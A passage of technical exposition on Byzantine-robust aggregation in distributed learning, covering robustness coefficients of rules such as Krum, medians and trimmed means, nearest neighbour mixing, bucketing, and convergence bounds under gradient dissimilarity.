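The analysis through $\kappa$ also gives better values of $\lambda$. For the coordinate-wise median with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and a model with many parameters, $\lambda$ is about 11.2 in Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof, while Allouah and colleagues' result implies 1.9.

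Agnostic robust aggregation, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced in 2022, treats the inputs as random. If the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most $\rho^2$, the expected squared error must be at most $c\,\frac{f}{n}\rho^2$ for some constant $c$. The same variance identity shows that an $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule satisfies this with $c = \kappa n/(2f)$. As the fraction $f/n$ of Byzantine workers shrinks, this $c$ stays bounded only if $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion.

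### Why κ cannot be zero

Suppose $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ workers send 1. If those $f$ workers are Byzantine, all the honest vectors are 0, so their variance is zero. An $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule must then output exactly 0, whatever its $\kappa$.

The same messages could have another explanation, in which all $f$ ones are honest, along with $n-2f$ of the zeros, and the other $f$ zeros are false. The honest mean is then $f/(n-f)$, but the server has received the same messages and still outputs 0. The honest variance is

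$$\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 + \frac{f}{n-f}\left(\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\right)^2 = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}.$$

Dividing the squared error by this variance gives the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues:

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

The bound is 0.125 when 10% of workers are Byzantine, 2 when 40% are, and 24.5 when 49% are. When half are Byzantine, no $\kappa$ works, because the honest set could consist entirely of zeros or entirely of ones, so the output would have to be both 0 and 1.

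With these messages, the largest distance between honest vectors is 1 and the error is $f/(n-f)$, so $\lambda$ must be at least $f/(n-f)$. Minimum diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest, has $\lambda = 2f/(n-f)$, twice this lower bound. Its running time grows with the number of possible sets of $n-f$ workers.

### The coefficients of the four rules

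Allouah and colleagues proved the following values of $\kappa$, where $r = f/(n-2f)$. The numerical columns are for 100 workers. The last column shows how computing time grows with the number of workers $n$ and parameters $d$.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 | $dn^2$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 | $dn$ |
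| Geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 | $dn + d/\epsilon^2$ for an $\epsilon$-approximation |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 | $dn\log n$ |
| Lower bound for any rule | $r$ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 | |

When few workers are Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a much smaller coefficient than the other three rules. Its coefficient falls in proportion to $f/n$, as the lower bound does, while theirs level off at 4 or 6.

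A better proof could not lower the bounds on $\kappa$ for Krum and the two medians to the general lower bound. Suppose there are 1,001 workers, one of them Byzantine. Half of the honest workers send $-1$, half send $+1$, and the Byzantine worker sends $+1$. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, but 501 of the 1,001 values are $+1$, so Krum and both medians return $+1$. Their squared error is 1, so their $\kappa$ is at least 1, while the general lower bound is $1/999$. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns $1/999$.

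The coefficient of the geometric median has a short proof. Let $y$ be the output and $m = \bar{x}_S$ the mean of the honest vectors. By the triangle inequality, every honest vector satisfies

$$\|y - x_i\| \ge \|y - m\| - \|x_i - m\|,$$

and every Byzantine vector satisfies

$$\|y - x_i\| \ge \|x_i - m\| - \|y - m\|.$$

There are $n-f$ inequalities of the first kind and $f$ of the second. Adding them all gives

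$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|y-x_i\| \ge (n-2f)\|y-m\| - \sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-m\| + \sum_{i\notin S}\|x_i-m\|.$$

Since $y$ minimises the total distance to the received vectors, the left-hand side is at most $\sum_{i=1}^n\|m-x_i\|$. Substituting this cancels the Byzantine terms, however large they are, and leaves

$$(n-2f)\,\|y-m\| \le 2\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-m\|.$$

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so squaring both sides gives

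$$\|y-m\|^2 \le \left(\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\right)^2 V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the honest vectors. The factor in front of $V$ is $4(1+r)^2$, because $(n-f)/(n-2f) = 1+r$.

The coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient as the geometric median. In one dimension, the median is a geometric median, so the bound holds in each coordinate. Squared distances and variances are both sums over coordinates, so adding the $d$ bounds gives the bound for vectors, with no extra factor of $d$.

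The trimmed mean does better because it averages almost the same values as the honest mean. Working in one coordinate, let $I$ be the $n-2f$ workers whose values survive the trimming. The deviations $x_i - m$ add up to zero over $S$, so subtracting that sum changes nothing:

$$\text{CWTM} - m = \frac{1}{n-2f}\left(\sum_{i\in I}(x_i-m) - \sum_{i\in S}(x_i-m)\right).$$

The terms for workers in both sets cancel. At most $f$ workers are only in $I$ and at most $2f$ are only in $S$, so at most $3f$ terms remain, and the square of their sum is at most $3f$ times the sum of their squares.

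Some of the remaining values may be Byzantine, but each of those survived the trimming. If $q$ Byzantine values survived, at most $f-q$ of the $f$ largest values are Byzantine, so at least $q$ honest values were trimmed from the top. The same goes for the bottom. Each surviving Byzantine value can therefore be paired with a trimmed honest value that is at least as far from $m$. The squares over $I$ only thus add up to no more than the squares over $S$ only, and altogether

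$$|\text{CWTM}-m|^2 \le \frac{6f}{(n-2f)^2}\sum_{i\in S}|x_i-m|^2.$$

This is $6r(1+r)$ times the variance. The factor $f$ comes from the number of terms that do not cancel. In the proof for the geometric median, the honest terms do not cancel in this way.

### Mixing each vector with its neighbours

Nearest neighbour mixing replaces each received vector $x_i$ with the average $y_i$ of the $n-f$ vectors nearest to it, including $x_i$ itself. The server then applies one of these rules to $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

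For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with $f = 1$, mixing replaces each input with the average of the four inputs nearest to it, counting itself. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, those are the same four numbers, which average 2.5. For 100, they are 2, 3, 4 and 100, which average 27.25. The median of the five mixed values is 2.5, which is the honest mean, whereas the median without mixing is 3.

A subtler attacker can do more damage. If the fifth worker sends 4.9 instead of 100, that number is among the four nearest neighbours of 3 and 4. The mixed numbers become 2.5, 2.5, 3.475, 3.475 and 3.475, with median 3.475. The plain median of the original numbers is still 3, so mixing nearly doubles the error here.

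The theorem of Allouah and colleagues says that if $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, then mixing followed by $F$ is $(f, \kappa')$-robust with

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

Therefore, if $\kappa$ is bounded by a constant, $\kappa'$ is of order $f/n$, the same order as the lower bound. All four rules have a bounded $\kappa$ as long as the fraction of Byzantine workers stays a fixed distance below one half.

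The proof first shows that averaging the neighbours of an honest vector gives a point near the honest mean. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the $n-f$ vectors nearest to some honest $x_i$. Both $\mathcal{N}$ and $S$ have $n-f$ members, so each has at most $f$ members that the other lacks. In the difference between their averages, the shared members cancel and at most $2f$ terms remain. No set of $n-f$ vectors has a smaller total squared distance to $x_i$ than $\mathcal{N}$, so both groups of remaining terms can be bounded using $S$ alone:

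$$\|y_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_j - x_i\|^2.$$

Averaging over all honest $i$ turns the right-hand side into an average over pairs, which is twice the honest variance. So

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the variance of the mixed honest vectors plus the squared distance by which mixing moved their mean. Applying $F$ to the mixed vectors adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times their variance. The total error, including the shift of the mean, is at most $\kappa+1$ times the left-hand side, which gives the theorem.

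Because of the constant 8, $\kappa'$ is smaller than the proven $\kappa$ for Krum and the two medians only when fewer than about one worker in ten is Byzantine. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, mixing weakens the geometric median's guarantee, raising the bound from 8.3 to 23. Yet when Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in that setting, with very different data on each worker, mixing raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 58% to 75%. These bounds do not explain that improvement. Mixing also improved the trimmed mean, whose $\kappa$ is already of the right order, and Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this.

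### Mixing at random

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) introduced bucketing, the random grouping method mentioned earlier. The server shuffles the vectors into buckets of size $s$ and averages each bucket, which reduces the variance in expectation over the shuffles.

For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and bucket size $s = 2$, the server forms two pairs and leaves one number by itself, with 15 equally likely groupings. If the pairs are $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, the bucket averages are 2.5, 2.5 and 100, and their median is 2.5. If the pairs are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,100\}$, the averages are 1.5, 51.5 and 4, and their median is 4. Over all 15 groupings, the median ranges from 2 to 4 and averages about 3.1.

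Bucketing can also fail to reduce the variance when there is no attacker. If the honest numbers are 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the shuffle puts equal numbers together, the bucket averages are 1 and 2, which have the same variance as the original numbers. For any fixed shuffle, some inputs give this result.

The other drawback is that bucketing can increase the fraction of bad inputs. One Byzantine vector can control its bucket's average, so if all $f$ Byzantine vectors land in different buckets, $f$ of the $n/s$ inputs are bad. To keep the bad inputs in the minority, $s$ can be at most about $n/(2f)$, which is about 2 when 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine.

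Nearest neighbour mixing avoids both problems, because it keeps all $n$ inputs and its bound holds in every round. Allouah and colleagues also measured the aggregation error relative to the honest spread during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with 2 of 17 workers Byzantine. The error was consistently lower and steadier with mixing. In the handwriting experiment, bucketing before the geometric median reduced the lowest accuracy from 58% to 40%.

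### Measuring spread in one direction

The variance in the definition of $\kappa$ adds up the spread in all $d$ coordinates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, use a stricter yardstick, the spread in whichever single direction it is largest. Let

$$\Sigma_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)(x_i-\bar{x}_S)^{\mathsf T}$$

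be the covariance matrix of the honest vectors. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and they add up to the total variance. The stricter definition requires

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$$

for every $S$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, also call this $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, so a $\kappa$ from one paper may not be comparable with a $\kappa$ from another. In one dimension, the two definitions coincide, and the lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ applies to both.

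The difference is largest when the honest vectors vary about equally in many directions. This happens in differentially private training, where workers add noise to every coordinate of their messages to hide individual data points. Suppose 100 honest workers train a model with a million parameters and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, so the total variance is about a million. A hundred vectors can spread around their mean in at most 99 perpendicular directions, so the variance in each is about 10,000. For the same $\kappa$, the stricter definition allows about a hundredth of the squared error.

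Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues introduced a rule for this definition, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). It averages the $n-f$ vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{SMEA}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \bar{x}_{S^*}, \qquad S^* \in \arg\min_{|S|=n-f}\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S).$$

Its $\kappa$ is of order $\frac{f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$, which is of order $f/n$ when the Byzantine fraction is bounded away from one half. In the paper's bound on the training error, requiring both privacy and robustness adds a term that does not grow with the number of parameters $d$. With the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the corresponding term has an extra factor of $d$.

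In one dimension, SMEA averages the $n-f$ numbers with the smallest variance, so it returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. A coordinated attack can still pull its output away from the honest mean. In a construction by Boudou and colleagues, the honest workers split into two equal groups and the Byzantine workers send values close to one group's. For example, suppose four honest workers send $-1$, $-1$, $1$ and $1$, and two Byzantine workers both send 2. SMEA then selects 1, 1, 2 and 2 and returns 1.5, although the honest mean is 0. The squared error is 2.25 times the honest variance, while the lowest ratio any rule could guarantee with four honest and two Byzantine workers is 1.

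The main obstacle to using SMEA is computation. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, a direct search must compare about 17 trillion sets. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a choice between conventional rules, which are efficient but lose much of their accuracy under privacy noise, and theoretically optimal rules, which require too much computation to be practical.

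### When nobody attacks

A server that uses a robust rule applies it in every round, including when all the workers are honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that several popular rules do worse than the plain average in that case, even if all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

In a simple example, an odd number of workers each send $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the plain average approaches it as the number of workers grows. Krum and the median always return $+1$ or $-1$, so their error stays at 1 however many workers there are.

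Nearest neighbour mixing largely fixes this case. Suppose 501 workers send $+1$, 500 send $-1$, and the server assumes $f = 10$. Mixing averages each $+1$ with the other 500 $+1$s and 490 of the $-1$s, which gives about 0.011, and the median of the mixed numbers is the same.

This can happen even when the inputs do not form two groups. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, which has a single peak and a long right tail. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, but its median is $2^{1/3}$, about 1.26. Even with infinitely many honest workers, the median is 0.24 below the mean, because it does not depend on how far the tail extends.

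A trimmed mean has a similar bias, but the bias shrinks as the trimmed mean discards fewer values. Trimming 10% of the values from each end gives 1.34 for this distribution, and trimming 1% gives 1.45. This matches the table of coefficients, where $\kappa$ approaches zero as $f/n$ does for the trimmed mean but not for the median.

Karimireddy and colleagues generalize these examples by proving that, on some simple convex problems with bounded gradient noise, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not reach the optimum, regardless of the number of workers and even when no workers are Byzantine. Ordinary distributed SGD does reach the optimum on these problems.

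They also trained on an imbalanced version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. Half of the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from examples of the same class are much more alike than gradients from different classes, so most of the received gradients cluster around the two most common classes. Krum and both medians return a vector near that cluster, so the trained model learned only those two classes.

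The failures depend on the shape of the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues think that medians and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a symmetric bell curve. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where gradients may form separate clusters or have long tails.

Better rules can reduce this loss but not remove it. Yang, Shi and Li (*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, 2025) analyse the aggregation error of robust rules when no worker is Byzantine, and conclude that robustness reduces accuracy in that case.

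If 80 workers send 0 and 20 send 1, as in the proof of the lower bound on $\kappa$, every rule that is $(f, \kappa)$-robust for $f = 20$ must output 0. If all 100 workers are honest, the correct output is 0.2. The 20 might be the only workers with examples of a rare class, and the server would then discard everything they report about it. A trimmed mean with $f = 5$ would output 0.167, but its guarantee would not hold if more than five workers were Byzantine.

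## From a robust rule to a proof that training converges

The coefficient $\kappa$ limits the server's error in a single round to a multiple of the honest variance. This variance changes from round to round as the model moves, so a theorem about training needs a bound on it at every model that training may reach.

### How much honest workers may disagree

Let $V(\theta)$ be the variance of the honest workers' gradients at $\theta$, that is, their average squared distance from the honest gradient. The simplest assumption, called bounded heterogeneity, is that a single constant $G$ works everywhere:

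$$V(\theta) \le G^2 \quad\text{for all } \theta.$$

Workers that hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 satisfy this. Their gradients are $\theta - a_i$, so moving $\theta$ shifts all four by the same amount, and their variance is 1.25 at every $\theta$. The variance is constant because the four losses have the same curvature.

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that the assumption fails even for least-squares regression with two honest workers. Each worker holds one data point, an input $x$ and a target $y$, and has the loss $\frac12(\theta x - y)^2$. The first worker's point is $(1, 0)$ and the second's is $(0, 1)$, so their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. Their average is $\theta/2$ and their variance is $\theta^2/4$. The variance grows without limit as $\theta$ grows, so no constant $G$ can bound it for every $\theta$.

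The remedy is to let the disagreement grow with the honest gradient. Honest workers satisfy $(G, B)$-gradient dissimilarity if

$$V(\theta) \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2 \quad\text{for all } \theta.$$

In the regression example, the squared honest gradient is also $\theta^2/4$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ fit exactly. Bounded heterogeneity is the special case $B = 0$.

Ruan and colleagues interpret $G$ as measuring how far apart the workers' minimisers are, and $B$ as measuring how much their gradients differ in scale. In the example, $\theta = 0$ minimises both losses (the second is flat), so only the scale differs. At a minimum of the honest loss the $B$ term vanishes, so $G^2$ must be at least the variance of the honest gradients there.

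For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues derive constants from the losses themselves. Suppose every honest worker's loss is convex and $L_{\max}$-smooth, and the honest loss satisfies the PL condition with constant $\mu$ and has its minimum at $\theta_*$. Then the condition holds with

$$G^2 = \frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\|^2, \qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1.$$

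The proof splits each worker's gradient at $\theta$ into its gradient at $\theta_*$ and the change between the two points. Convexity and smoothness bound the average squared change by $2L_{\max}$ times the excess honest loss, and PL bounds that excess by $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2/(2\mu)$. The factors of 2 in the result come from $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$ and make the bound somewhat loose. In the regression example, the formula gives $B^2 = 3$, although $B^2 = 1$ is enough.

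### One step of training

Let $\bar g_t = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})$ be the honest gradient in round $t$, which the server does not have. Let $R_t$ be the output of the aggregation rule and $e_t = R_t - \bar g_t$ its error. The server sets $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - R_t/L$.

**Smoothness.** An $L$-smooth honest loss satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac1L\langle \bar g_t, R_t\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\|R_t\|^2.$$

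Substituting $R_t = \bar g_t + e_t$ makes the two terms in $\langle\bar g_t, e_t\rangle$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac{\|\bar g_t\|^2}{2L} + \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{2L}.$$

So the loss falls whenever the error is shorter than the honest gradient, whichever way the error points.

Without smoothness, gradient descent can fail to converge even when every worker is honest. For example, the loss $|\theta|$ has a kink at zero. With a step size of 0.3, gradient descent from $\theta = 0.1$ alternates between 0.1 and $-0.2$, where the gradient has length 1. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) assumes a weaker condition, which lets the loss bend more sharply where its gradient is large, and removes the squares from the definition of robustness.

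**Robustness.** If at most $f$ workers are Byzantine and the rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, then $\|e_t\|^2$ is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients. With the plain average, a single Byzantine worker can make $R_t = -\bar g_t$, so the error is twice as long as the honest gradient and the model moves uphill. The bound also assumes that honest workers send full gradients, so that the mean of their messages is exactly $\bar g_t$. Gradients computed on random samples add noise, and the proof is then longer.

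**Heterogeneity.** The $(G,B)$ condition replaces the unknown variance:

$$\|e_t\|^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\|\bar g_t\|^2.$$

Without such a condition, the error could grow without limit as training changes the model. The proof needs the inequality only at the models reached during training, but Byzantine workers influence which models those are, so theorems assume it for every model.

Together, the three inequalities give

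$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac{1-\kappa B^2}{2L}\|\bar g_t\|^2 + \frac{\kappa G^2}{2L}.$$

If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the loss falls at every step where the squared norm of the honest gradient exceeds $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Below that level, the loss may rise by at most $\kappa G^2/(2L)$ in one step.

If $\kappa B^2 \ge 1$, the inequality guarantees no progress, however large the gradient is, because the error can be as long as the honest gradient and cancel it. Suppose two honest workers hold the first regression point, two hold the second, and a Byzantine worker always sends 0. The server receives $\theta, \theta, 0, 0, 0$. The median is 0, so a model that starts at $\theta = 10$ stays there, although the honest loss has its minimum at $\theta = 0$. Here $B^2 = 1$, and the median's squared error equals the honest variance, so its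 $\kappa$ is at least 1. The trimmed mean returns $\theta/3$ for the same messages, and training converges to the minimum.

### Adding up the steps

Rearranging the one-step inequality and summing it over $T$ rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel:

$$(1-\kappa B^2)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\bar g_t\|^2 \le T\kappa G^2 + 2L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_T)\big).$$

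The final loss is at least $\mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}$, so dividing by $(1-\kappa B^2)T$ gives the theorem of Allouah and colleagues:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}\big)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The last term falls as $1/T$. The other term is the error floor, which remains however long training runs. This step needs the assumption that the loss is bounded below, because a loss that decreases forever at a constant slope satisfies every other premise, but its gradient never shrinks.

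The theorem does not need convexity, and it holds on every run. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proved a similar bound in 2022, but only in expectation, because their method relies on bucketing.

When $B = 0$, the floor is $\kappa G^2$, a quarter of the $4\kappa G^2$ in Allouah and colleagues' *Fixing by Mixing*. However, it applies to the average over all rounds, not to the model whose aggregate has the smallest norm.

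### Under the PL condition

If the honest loss also satisfies PL, the squared gradient is at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss. Let $E_t = \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}$. The one-step inequality becomes

$$E_t \le \left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)\right)E_{t-1} + \frac{\kappa G^2}{2L}.$$

Each round shrinks the old excess loss by a constant factor and adds a constant amount. Repeating this $T$ times and summing the geometric series gives

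$$E_T \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} + \left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)\right)^T E_0.$$

This bounds the loss itself, at the last model. Without PL, only the bound on the average squared gradient remains.

The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ also slows training. In the earlier example with $L = 100\mu$, honest training took about 460 steps to remove 99% of the excess loss. The second term takes about 610 steps to shrink by 99% when $\kappa B^2 = 0.25$, and about 1,380 steps when $\kappa B^2 = 2/3$.

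This slowdown can happen. Suppose the honest loss is $\frac{L}{2}\theta^2$ and the error cancels a fraction $\sqrt{\kappa}B$ of the honest gradient in every round. A single step would reach the minimum without the error, but with it each step multiplies the excess loss by $\kappa B^2$, exactly as the bound allows. Allouah and colleagues also saw robust training slow down in experiments, but they leave open whether every robust method must slow down in this way.

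For convex losses, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ can be very restrictive. If $L_{\max} = 10\mu$, the general formula gives $B^2 = 19$, so $\kappa$ must be below $1/19$. Even the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, is that small only when fewer than one worker in 21 is Byzantine. Liu and colleagues' theorem about discarding the longest gradients has the same limit.

### An example with twenty workers

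Suppose $n = 20$, $G^2 = 1$ and $B^2 = 2$, and the server has a rule with the ideal coefficient $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$. The floor simplifies to

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} = \frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f} = \frac{f}{20-4f}.$$

| Byzantine workers $f$ | Ideal $\kappa$ | Slowdown factor $1-\kappa B^2$ | Floor on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
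| 3 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | no bound |

Going from two Byzantine workers to four raises $\kappa$ by a factor of 2.7 but the floor by a factor of 6, because the denominator shrinks at the same time. At $f = 5$, a quarter of the workers, the bound fails. With $B = 0$ the floor there would be only 0.5, so the failure comes entirely from the part of the disagreement that grows with the gradient. (A better proof would not help, since Allouah and colleagues show that no algorithm has a finite guarantee at this point.)

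The coefficients proven for practical rules give much weaker results. The trimmed mean has $\kappa \le 0.35$ for $f = 1$, which gives a floor of 1.19. For $f = 2$ its proven coefficient is 0.84, so $\kappa B^2$ may exceed 1 and the theorem does not apply. The proven coefficients of Krum and the two medians are above 4, too large even for one Byzantine worker. Nearest neighbour mixing doesn't help. Applied before a trimmed mean with $f = 1$, it raises the proven coefficient from 0.35 to 0.57, just over the limit of 0.5.

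The server also has to choose an estimate $\hat f$ without knowing the true number $f$ of Byzantine workers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that overestimating is safe but weakens the guarantee. A rule built for $\hat f$ Byzantine workers keeps its coefficient $\kappa$ when only $f < \hat f$ are Byzantine, but $\kappa$ cannot be below $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. If $\hat f = 4$ and $f = 2$, then $\kappa$ is at least 0.29, and the theorem's floor is at least 0.67 instead of 0.17.

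The floor also depends on the choice of $G$ and $B$, since more than one pair can satisfy the condition for the same data. Suppose two honest workers have gradients $1.5\theta + 1$ and $0.5\theta - 1$. Their mean is $\theta$ and their variance is $(1+\theta/2)^2$. The condition holds with $G^2 = 2$, $B^2 = 0.5$ and also with $G^2 = B^2 = 1.25$. For $\kappa = 0.1$, the first pair gives a floor of 0.21 and the second gives 0.14, but for $\kappa = 0.5$ the first gives 1.33 and the second 1.67. The theorem holds for every valid pair, so one can use whichever gives the lowest floor.

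### Can a rule reach the ideal coefficient?

Allouah and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were unaware of a rule that attains the lower bound, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$. Later work has narrowed the gap. The 2025 paper on estimating $f$ proves that some rule has a coefficient of at most $84f/(n-2f)$, the right form but with a very large constant. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) makes a weaker claim than matching the lower bound, that of "state-of-the-art constant factors" for a multivariate version of Huber's estimator, a classical compromise between the mean and the median.

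The 2026 paper *Byzantine Machine Learning* studies a rule's exact coefficient $\kappa^*$, the smallest $\kappa$ for which the rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust. It analyses MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer to Krum and which averages the $m$ vectors with the best Krum scores. For $m = n-f$ and $n > 3f$, it proves that MultiKrum's $\kappa^*$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$, four times the ideal.

The proof is an example in which $f$ workers send $-1$, $n-2f$ send 0, and $f$ send a number just below 1. The numbers near 1 are slightly closer to the zeros than the $-1$s are, so MultiKrum keeps them, drops the $-1$s, and returns about $f/(n-f)$. But if the workers sending the numbers near 1 are Byzantine, the honest mean is $-f/(n-f)$. The error is twice as large as in the example behind the general lower bound, while the honest variance is the same. In the example with twenty workers, MultiKrum's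 $\kappa B^2$ is therefore at least 1 once two workers are Byzantine. The paper leaves open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians.

The ideal coefficient is nevertheless attainable, by a rule that is too slow to be practical. Consider one coordinate. For each set $S$ of $n-f$ workers, let $\bar x_S$ and $\sigma_S$ be the mean and standard deviation of their values. An output achieves the coefficient $\kappa$ if it lies in all of the intervals

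$$\left[\bar x_S - \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma_S,\ \ \bar x_S + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma_S\right].$$

Intervals on a line have a point in common if every two of them overlap, so it is enough to check pairs. Let $S$ and $S'$ each contain $k$ workers that the other lacks, where $k \le f$. Let $c$ be the mean value of the workers they share, $u$ the mean of those only in $S$, and $v$ the mean of those only in $S'$. The centres of the two intervals are $k|u-v|/(n-f)$ apart. The gap between $u$ and $c$ alone forces

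$$\sigma_S \ge \frac{\sqrt{k(n-f-k)}}{n-f}\,|u-c|,$$

and the same holds for $S'$ with $v$ in place of $u$. Since $|u-c|+|v-c| \ge |u-v|$, the intervals overlap if $\kappa \ge k/(n-f-k)$. The right-hand side is largest at $k = f$, where it equals $f/(n-2f)$. Choosing a common point in each coordinate gives the same coefficient for vectors, because squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates.

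For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with $f = 1$, the five intervals overlap from 2.99 to 3.15, which includes the median, 3. With twenty workers and $f = 4$, a direct search has to compute 4,845 intervals for each coordinate of the model.

### What a modular proof costs

The proof uses only one property of the aggregation rule, its coefficient $\kappa$. Anyone who bounds $\kappa$ for a new rule therefore gets a convergence theorem without analysing training. A tighter bound for an existing rule also tightens its convergence guarantee. For example, the MultiKrum paper lowers Krum's proven coefficient slightly, from $6(1+r)$ to about $5.83(1+r)$ with $r = f/(n-2f)$, which lowers every floor computed for Krum.

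The proof assumes that the rule makes its largest permitted error in every round. Ruan and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing, for any $G$, $B$ and $\kappa$ with $\kappa B^2 < 1$, a problem and an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule for which the squared gradient ends up at least of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. So no proof that uses only $\kappa$, $G$ and $B$ can guarantee a floor of a lower order. For example, suppose that the honest workers hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the aggregate exceeds the honest gradient by $\sqrt{1.25\kappa}$ in every round. The model then settles $\sqrt{1.25\kappa}$ below the honest mean, where the squared gradient is $1.25\kappa = \kappa G^2$.

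A proof about a particular rule on particular data might give a much lower error bound. If the server uses the median and a fifth worker is Byzantine, the model ends up between 2 and 3 whatever that worker sends, so the squared gradient is at most 0.25. The median's proven coefficient for five workers is 7.1, which gives a floor of 8.9. Its exact coefficient would still give a floor of at least 1.25, because the regression example showed that the coefficient cannot be below 1. The coefficient has to cover the case where the honest workers split into two equal groups, even if that never happens in a given run.

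The proof also doesn't use the direction of the errors. Suppose the honest loss is $\frac12\theta^2$, the step size is 0.1, and the error alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. Successive errors nearly cancel, and the squared gradient settles at about 0.003. With this smaller step size, the same proof bounds the long-run average squared gradient only by 1, the same bound it gives when the error is always $+1$.

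## What no algorithm can achieve

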